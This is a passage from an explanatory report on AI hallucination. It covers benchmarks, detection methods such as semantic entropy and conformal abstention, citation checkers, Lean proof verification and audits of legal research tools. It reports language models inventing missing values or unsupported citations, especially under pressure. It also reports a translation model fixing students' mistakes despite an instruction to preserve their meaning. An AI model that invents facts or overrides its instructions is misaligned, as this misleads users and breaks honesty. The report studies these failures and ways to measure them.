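Even when a search finds the right page, that page may not contain the answer. *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test of this by Earn Honest Dollar, which runs a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another. The company tested whether programs that extract data from web pages invent values for missing fields. It made pairs of pages that were identical except for one row, such as the current price, which was missing from the second page. Both pages contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00". The correct output for the second page is an empty field.

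The 16 language models in the test filled in 70.7% of the missing fields. When the prompt told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess, they filled in 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values on 36 pages to six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 to one. Firecrawl, a commercial extraction service, still filled in 24 of 36 with the instruction.

Each program ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. The score also covers only pages where the field was missing, so a program that left every field empty would have come first. But the instruction had a large effect on nearly every model. If these rates applied to the misses in the antibiotic example, the overall error rate would be 11.6% without the instruction and 6.5% with it.

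Models can still invent evidence when given a long document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested them with 204 questions about metrics that the document didn't contain. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it only 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%. At least one recent system can therefore handle such questions very well, but developers can't assume that every strong model will.

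### Short factual questions

Search works best when a question has one short, undisputed answer. On SimpleQA, according to Fan and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with search reached 90% accuracy, and GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. Probably about 3% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. In the results that Kalai and colleagues used, o4-mini, a weaker model, got only about a fifth of the questions right.

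Retrieval is easy for questions like these because their wording usually makes a good query and a single page often contains the whole answer. The model then only has to write a name or a date, which leaves few opportunities to add anything the page doesn't support.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 30.6% on a test without search and 73.2% on a test with it. The two tests use different questions, so the difference doesn't measure what search adds. Hacks/Hackers warns that Google designed the benchmark and a Google model leads it, although Google keeps some of the questions private to discourage developers from tuning models to them.

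### Long answers with citations

Lawyers and doctors often need explanations rather than names and dates. In February 2026, Fan and colleagues released HalluHard, a benchmark with 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier audit of commercial legal research tools. In one of them, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother about 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the witness may repeat this in court.

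After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations. This makes the claims easier to check but may add pressure, much as a required field does. The pressure is milder in the legal version, where the instruction applies only "if relevant legal cases or law articles exist".

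To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each subject except programming, where they used all 200. A language model extracts the claims that have citations, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer. An automatic judge then checks each claim through its own process of retrieval:

1. It writes a search query based on the claim and gets five results.
2. It opens a few of them, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and decides whether it needs to search again. It can search up to five times.
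3. A program selects the passages most similar to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web more freely takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of claims the judge could check. An invented statement without a citation therefore doesn't affect the rate.

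Because the judge relies on retrieval, it can fail in the same ways as the systems it grades. If it misses the relevant passage, it may mark a supported claim as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues designed the judge to read full documents because SAFE, an older automatic judge, reads only search-result snippets, which often leave out the table or footnote containing the evidence for a technical claim.

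To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether the source existed for 93.5% of the claims and on whether it supported the claim for 92.5%. The judge matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on existence and 87.9% on support, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. This agreement is good, but the judge's lead over SAFE on support amounts to only about seven claims. If all of the judge's disagreements with the students about support were in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%.

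The judge's instructions are also strict. In the legal version, a real case cited with the wrong year counts the same as an invented case, and so does a description that the source only partly supports. A hallucination rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that models made up 30% of what they wrote.

### How much search helped

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without search. For programming, the rate is the share of answers that use at least one package, function or function argument that doesn't exist. The researchers scored whole answers because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer.

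| Model | Search | Average | Law | Programming | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 60.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 53.8% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 38.2% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. The benefit was greatest for research papers and medical guidelines. The rate rose slightly with search for Claude in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence that search helped in either case.

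For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted each kind of failure separately. Search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and of GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content remained much more common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Subtracting the bad references from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it. With search, the share of these claims fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude, but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Almost all of the reduction in GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on research questions therefore matches the fall in bad references. Search made GPT-5.2 much less likely to give a bad reference, but no more likely to report a real source accurately.

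One likely cause is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may see a paper's title and summary, then write about details that appear only in the full text. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which may explain why Claude's claims had better support. If so, a tool that let the models read PDFs could reduce these errors considerably. Part of Claude's advantage would also have come from choosing sources that are easier for the models to read, which may not be the best ones for a specialist.

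More reasoning gave mixed results. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models also cited more sources with more effort, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

### Later turns and obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues looked for incorrect references from the first turn that reappeared later, to support their view that early errors carry forward. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references, or 20%, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%.

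Repeated references show that errors can carry forward, but a rate of 4% seems too low to explain much of an increase in hallucination. Counting repeated references would miss subtler effects, such as a false claim that leads the model to look for further support. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal conversations, the researchers told the model playing the user to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. A question about a particular precedent gives a model more chances to invent one. In programming, where later questions tended to concern a narrower problem, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the errors in the first answer, asking the same follow-up question, and checking whether the later hallucinations disappear.

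The researchers also gave the models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, without asking for long answers. Some were about real but little-known works, such as "Surface 6" by the artist Abir Karmakar, and others were about invented ones, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte. The models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more on the real ones.

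This fits the evidence from inside models that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline to answer. An obscure artist may appear in the training data just often enough to seem familiar, but too rarely for the model to know the size of a painting. Retrieval could help most with such subjects, provided that the system searches. If the model decides when to search, the same familiarity might lead it to answer without looking anything up.

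### Facts in weights and facts in a store

Retrieval leaves the knowledge in a model's weights in place, so the model can always answer from that instead of from the retrieved text. Some researchers have instead tried to move facts into a separate store that the model learns to use during training.

A model's ordinary weights do not store each fact in a separate entry, so nobody can list everything the model knows, and changing one fact can disturb others. In a database, an editor can inspect, correct or delete a single entry. A database can also return an empty result when it has no matching entry, whereas a language model's weights always produce probabilities for the next token, even when the question is about a stranger's birthday.

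In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) added database lookups to the training text. A sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, might contain a query for his date of birth, followed by the date from the database. During training, they ignored the model's errors in predicting the retrieved values. This taught the model to write the query but did much less to make it memorise the date. When the trained model writes a query, a program inserts the value from the database, and the model continues from there. The models performed competitively with much larger ones on standard tests.

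A memory layer puts the store inside the network, as a very large set of trainable keys, each paired with a value. For each token, the layer compares the model's internal state with the keys, selects the few that match best and adds a weighted mixture of their values to that state. Because the layer uses only a few entries at a time, developers can enlarge the store without adding much computation. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues scaled such stores to 128 billion parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, with especially large gains on factual tasks.

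*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler kind of address. Its module, Engram, turns the last few tokens of text into a location in a table and fetches what is stored there. The model can then reduce the influence of an entry that doesn't suit the context. Compared with a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, a version with 27 billion parameters scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The larger gain on reasoning suggests that, besides storing extra facts, the table may free the rest of the network from work that a lookup can do.

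These results show better accuracy, which doesn't necessarily mean less hallucination. MMLU normally gives no credit for abstaining, so a model can improve its score without becoming more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. A memory layer always selects its best matches, however poor, and Engram's address always leads to some entry, so neither returns an empty result. A larger store also won't contain a person's birthday if it never appeared in the training data.

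Internal stores could still help with facts that appeared in training but that the ordinary weights store poorly. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to books and articles to this poor storage. A direct test would compare models with and without a memory layer on references known to be in their training data, counting errors and abstentions separately.

### Memories that agents write

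An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, and it may work with the same person for months. Their full conversation history is often too long for the model's prompt, so the agent saves short notes and retrieves the relevant ones later. The model writes these notes itself, unlike the hospital's guidelines, so they can contain hallucinations.

A client might say that her sister had epilepsy as a child, and an assistant for social workers might save the note "Client has a history of epilepsy". If a social worker asked about the client's medical needs three months later, the system would retrieve the right note and the model would report it accurately. Checking the answer against the memory would not catch the error, because the assistant made it when writing the note. Only the original conversation can reveal it.

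Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed *HaluMem* to find the step at which such errors arise by testing saving, updating and answering separately. Earlier tests mostly checked only the final answers, so they couldn't show whether a system had saved a false note, failed to update an old one or misread a correct one. *HaluMem* contains about 15,000 facts that a system should remember and 3,500 questions, based on simulated conversations that can exceed a million tokens per user. The researchers found that existing memory systems tended to create and accumulate hallucinations while saving and updating notes, and that these errors then spread to the answers.

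Even a low rate of invention can matter when an agent reads many notes at once. If 2% of its notes contain an invention and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 retrieved notes contains an invention is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Retrieved notes become part of the prompt, and *PHRBench* found that models seldom correct hallucinations that are already there.

Developers can make false notes easier to find by storing each note with the date, the speaker, and the exact words of the conversation. A social worker who opened the note about epilepsy would then see that the client was talking about her sister. The model can still misread the conversation, but this keeps a source that the model didn't write.

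### Choices left to the model

In the usual design, a model with retrieval or memory can ignore a document, answer after an empty search or add a detail that no source contains. Pressure can therefore still affect the answer, as in the antibiotic example, where abstention after a failed search fell from 60% to 20%.

A developer can take some of these decisions away from the model. If a program returned "no guideline found" whenever the search failed, without asking the model for an answer, the error rate in the example would be 4.5% with or without pressure. But the program would have to recognise a failed search, which is difficult because a search by embeddings always returns the closest passages, even if they come from the guideline for children. If the program recognised 80% of the failures, the error rate would be 5.3% without pressure and 6.1% with it, so pressure would add less than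 one percentage point instead of four. A program strict enough to do this would probably also reject some searches that had found the right guideline, and each of those would become a false abstention.

The program could also copy the dose from a table in the guideline and print it in a separate field. That field would then show a wrong dose only if the table was wrong or the program chose the wrong row. If the model still writes the explanation underneath, however, it can still invent a dose or another detail there, such as a seven-day course of treatment.

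## Experiments that check an answer before it is released

A system has to check the answer itself to catch details that the model invents as it writes. The weakest checks show only that the model keeps giving the same answer. Others show that a cited source exists, or that it supports the claim. A proof checker shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions by logic alone. Fewer statements can qualify for the stronger guarantees.

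### Asking the same question several times

A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well but often changes its answer when it is guessing. For example, a chatbot gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A program that compared the three dates would have had good reason to withhold all of them.

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. Their model answered each question ten times, and a program put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, so that neither could be true without the other. The simpler version of their score then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

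H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A system can decline to answer whenever the entropy is above a threshold.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording. It also raised some false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked like a guess.

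These results come from models released in 2023, such as Llama 2. In a newer test, *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595, while a combination of 31 signals reached 0.825 in its best run. The tests used different questions and models, so the lower score doesn't show that the method has become less effective, but its performance does depend on where developers use it.

Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average, which would reduce ten answers to about six. Long texts take more compute because each claim needs its own test. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer every question three more times. A paragraph with ten claims would need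 at least 30 extra answers.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors by asking open models the same question 15 more times. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 later answers meant the same thing as the original.

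Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The score can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while models vary some of their correct answers. The method can therefore rate these errors as less likely to be wrong than correct answers.

On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one sample to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A consistency check will therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models, at least in the two model families that Tan and colleagues tested.

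A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. But two models that learned the same misconception from the web would still agree on it.

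Pressure could make a guess more consistent without making it more accurate. In the pain experiment, if a user suggests "about an 8 out of 10" and the model copies that number on every attempt, a consistency check will show perfect agreement. Repeating the question without the user's estimate would be a better test, because it would show whether the 8 came from the transcript or from the user.

### Setting the threshold from past errors

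A developer who uses semantic entropy, or any other score, still has to decide where to put the threshold. Conformal abstention sets it from questions with known answers, so as to cap the rate of wrong answers. In the simplest version, the developer chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past questions, k is the number of wrong answers that the threshold would have released, and α is the cap. With 999 past questions and a cap of 5%, the threshold may release at most 49 wrong answers. The chance that the system releases a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5%, even if the score is poor. A poor score makes the system decline more questions.

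This version counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones. A doctor is more likely to care about the share of wrong answers among those she sees. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions that a system must decline to meet such a target. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

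μ is the model's error rate before any filtering. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target is 5%, it must decline at least 26% of questions. Even this assumes a perfect filter that removes only wrong answers. Real scores rank some correct answers below wrong ones, so a real system has to decline more. Simpler ways of setting the threshold missed their error targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of the settings that Kotte examined.

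A guaranteed limit on errors is useful only if the limit is low enough for the task. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents a method that limits both how often a model answers and how often its answers are wrong. Across six datasets, the released answers were right 75.0% of the time on average, the best result among the methods compared. That would be an improvement for a trivia game, but one wrong answer in four would be unacceptable in a medical record.

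A cap on the average error rate can also hide concentrated errors. If 90% of a clinic's questions are routine and have a 2% error rate, the other 10% can have a 32% error rate without exceeding a 5% cap overall.

Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the new questions and the calibration questions could have come from the same source in any order. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on separate questions, but does not claim that the resulting error rate will hold if the questions change. Pressure is one such change, so a threshold based on neutral requests guarantees nothing when a physician forbids the model to abstain, even if the medical content is identical. Developers could include insistent requests among the calibration questions, but they would need to know how common such requests are.

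*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption by adjusting the system as feedback arrives. This suits a service where users quickly learn whether an answer was right, but in social care, a false statement in an assessment might not be discovered for months, if ever.

Conformal methods can also remove individual claims from a long answer. The remaining sentences may not fit together, so some systems ask a language model to rewrite them. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this brings back the risk of made-up claims, because the rewriting happens after the check. Its method avoids the rewrite by favouring complete answers that are likely to be reliable.

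### A gate that combines three signals

The gate that Hintsanen tested combines stability with a crude measure of support. It calculates a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three attempts that agree with the majority answer. P measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the answer to a rephrased question. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, which happens when A, P and C add up to less than 1.35.

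The formula has no term for disagreement between sources, which explains why most answers passed the gate when two sources conflicted. In those cases, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even at these minimum values, S is 1 − 1.39/3 = 0.54, so the answer passes.

Counting shared words is also a poor test of whether a source supports a statement. Suppose a client's notes contain the sentence "Client denies any history of epilepsy", and the model writes "Client has a history of epilepsy". Nearly every content word in the false statement appears in the notes, so C is close to 1.

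Hintsanen asked 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds, with and without the gate, and with and without an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient. The table shows GPT-4o mini's errors on four of the five kinds. The insistent prompts combined an unanswerable question with a demand for a confident answer.

| Kind of question and error | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
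| Answerable: declined | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Conflicting sources: answered | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Related text without the answer: answered | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Insistent prompt: answered | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On insistent prompts, the gate reduced invented answers from five to one, while the instruction eliminated them. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both reached zero hallucinations with the instruction alone, so their results don't support Hintsanen's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate to the instruction reduced hallucinations from three to two in 50 questions. Using both takes about 22 model calls per question.

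With only ten questions of each kind, even zero errors is weak evidence, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 26%. All three models are also old and come from OpenAI.

The gate did much better on the 100 questions with no supporting text, where every answer counted as a hallucination. It blocked 98% to 100% of answers from all three models. But C is always zero on these questions, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. A developer could get the same result with far less effort by having a program decline whenever the user supplies no text.

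The gate also depends on randomness in the model's replies. If a developer sets the model to always choose the most likely token, its three attempts may be identical, which would make A equal 1 even if the answer is wrong.

### Looking up sources

A citation lookup compares the model's output with a record that the model didn't write, so repeating an invented reference doesn't help it pass. The tool in *CheckIfExist* queries the databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds.

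In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this tool and four others on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including incorrect titles, mismatched authors and references they couldn't verify.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
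| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the sound references. Suppose a model writes 1,000 references and invents 100 of them. At these rates, RefChecker would flag 97 of the inventions and about 456 real references, so more than four in five flags would be false alarms. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about half of the real references. Badalova and Mayr recommend using such tools to screen references, then checking the flagged ones by hand.

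Some of the false alarms come from errors in extracting references from PDFs. A system that checks its own references before release could avoid these errors, because it can store the title, authors and year separately from the start. Gaps in the databases could still cause false alarms.

A system that supplies the documents itself can use a stricter rule. The research assistant in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) gives each document and passage an identifier, and its answers may cite only identifiers from the current session's evidence table. A program rejects any others, and the system then tries once more or abstains. Because the identifiers must match exactly, the program doesn't have to determine whether a slightly different title refers to the same paper. This design makes it hard for the model to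 cite an invented source, but the model can still attach a valid identifier to a claim that the passage doesn't support.

### Checking what a source supports

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in legal writing, shows how the task gets harder at each step. Under its instructions, a checker first determines whether the case exists under the given name. If it doesn't, everything attributed to it counts as hallucinated. The checker then determines whether each quotation appears word for word in the court's opinion, and finally whether the court held what the writer claims.

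A program can check a quotation by searching for the exact words, allowing for ellipses and altered letters in brackets. But in one of the benchmark's examples, only the words "critical factor" are in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence is the writer's own account of the ruling, so the sentence could pass the check and still misstate the law.

Developers often check the writer's account with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, or with a judge model. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge model can catch subtler problems but tends to hallucinate itself and is expensive to use. Fan and colleagues' judge was also less reliable at judging support than existence.

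*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by showing users only exact excerpts from research papers. After a search, a small classifier marks the relevant words in each passage, and the system displays only those words. Invented wording can appear only if something corrupts the text, such as a faulty PDF conversion.

Choosing the right excerpt is still difficult. The researchers tested several models on 20 queries, with five passages for each. Their classifier found 45% of the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, and about 65% of the words it selected were marked. Mistral Small, a much larger language model, found 73% of the marked words when prompted to select longer excerpts, but only 34% of the words it selected were marked.

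The annotators had found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 passages. The classifier selected nothing from 60, so it must have missed at least seven relevant passages. Mistral selected nothing from 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. One query was about the number of training examples left after downsampling, a way of shrinking a dataset. The passage gave other statistics about the data but didn't mention downsampling, and four of the models quoted from it anyway.

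The classifier takes about half a second per passage on an ordinary processor. Recski and colleagues call their approach "hallucination-free", which is fair for the wording, but a reader may still draw a false conclusion from it. If the notes say that a client's sister "had epilepsy as a child" and the system displays only those five words, the quotation is accurate, but a social worker may think the client had epilepsy.

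### Templates and compulsory fields

Constrained decoding checks the form of an answer while the model writes it. At each step, a program rules out every token that would break the template, so the finished answer always has the right fields and permitted values. The program doesn't test whether any of those values are true.

Constrained decoding can also remove the only honest response. When Usman used it with required fields and no option for missing evidence, five open models invented reactions to the social-media post in 98% to 100% of trials. The models could no longer refuse in prose because the program blocked the words they needed.

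Some prompts require the model to invent missing values. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, instructs the model to enter the first permitted value when a compulsory field has no value and the template supplies no default. If a sentiment field listed "positive" first, every missing sentiment would become positive under this rule. The same prompt fills missing text fields with hash characters, which is much safer because nobody would mistake "###" for a customer's words.

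Usman suggests a program that inspects templates before use and flags every compulsory field that has a fixed list of values and no way to indicate missing evidence. He says this would have caught every case in which a model invented answers 100% of the time under the compulsory template. Adding a way to indicate missing evidence isn't always enough, since many models ignored it. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the untranscribed calls, it replied with its own small template, which gave the status as "insufficient_data" and included a reason. Software could accept such a reply as a valid abstention instead of treating it as a crash.

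Tests of these systems also need to separate inventions from omissions. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a hallucination when the model fills in a field that should be empty, and an omission when it leaves out a field whose value is in the source. A developer can then see whether a stricter template prevents inventions or merely causes the model to leave out real information.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or from results already proved. The check is the same whether a person or a language model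 wrote the proof, and however confident the writer was.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

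Checkers can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions an earlier bug that affected Lean's soundness, the property that it accepts only valid proofs. This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relied on several checkers in different programming languages. Two of them have a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. An invalid step in Alpöge's proof would have had to get past all of these programs.

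Even a perfect checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that some point in the set is at least as high as all the others. If a translator swaps two phrases, the statement becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is true of any function because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement, and a careless reader might mistake the statement for the theorem.

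Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described this statement the year before. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Such care isn't universal. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a Xena passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code's main theorem is only a corollary in that paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who read only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily be misled.

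Language models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean can also hide mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns a false statement into a true one. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that kept the Lean version from compiling. The model fixed the mistake despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. In Usman's experiments with compulsory fields, the need to produce valid output also overrode an instruction.

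Most statements in a clinical or legal report have no formal version to prove, but some calculations do. One example is the dose for the dog that needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and whose owner doesn't mention its weight. A model could prove that the dose is 100 mg only by adding the assumption that the dog weighs 20 kg. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and Sutherland used this to confirm that the Riemann proof depends only on three standard ones. The invented weight would have to appear either in such a list or in the theorem's statement, where a vet could see it and ask the owner for the real weight.

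## Audits and incident records from tools in use

Most lawyers and doctors use retrieval and output checks as part of a product that somebody else built, and they use it while other work is waiting. Audits measure how often such a product errs on a chosen set of questions or documents. Incident records list errors that somebody caught after a person had relied on them. Neither isolates the effect of pressure, because neither compares the same request with and without it.

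### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes vendors' promises about the chatbots they added to their legal databases. LexisNexis offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". In spring 2024, the researchers tested three tools that retrieve legal documents before answering: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

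The journal version of the audit, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), describes 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on changes in the law. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't later drop any that the tools answered well.

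The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth person, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, much like Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Its frequent abstention therefore kept its overall hallucination rate down, but the answers it did complete were still unreliable.

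Length explains part of Westlaw's higher rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. If errors were spread evenly over the text, a tool that erred in 17% of 219-word answers would err in about 26% of 350-word ones. By that rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half of the gap.

Many of the errors were misreadings of real sources. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a matter of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

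LexisNexis could defend its promise even here, because the link led to a real case. A Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to count only invented authorities as hallucinations, although a colleague used a broader definition. Magesh and colleagues object that under such a narrow definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations. Their definition suits lawyers better, because an irrelevant case with a working link can be harder to spot than a fake one.

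The audit provides only weak evidence about pressure. The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, but there were only 22 of these, and some premises may have been absurd enough to reject easily. GPT-4, tested without retrieval, hallucinated more than the legal tools. But only GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so retrieval may not account for the whole difference.

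Thomson Reuters hadn't made Westlaw's tool generally available for research, and the results for it first appeared in a June 2024 update of the preprint. All three products may have changed since then. HalluHard, which took most of its legal questions from this audit, gives an indirect update. It found that newer models with web search still hallucinated in about a third of their cited claims about law. The similar numbers don't rule out improvement, because HalluHard's rates are per claim and the audit's are per answer.

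### Summaries of hospital records

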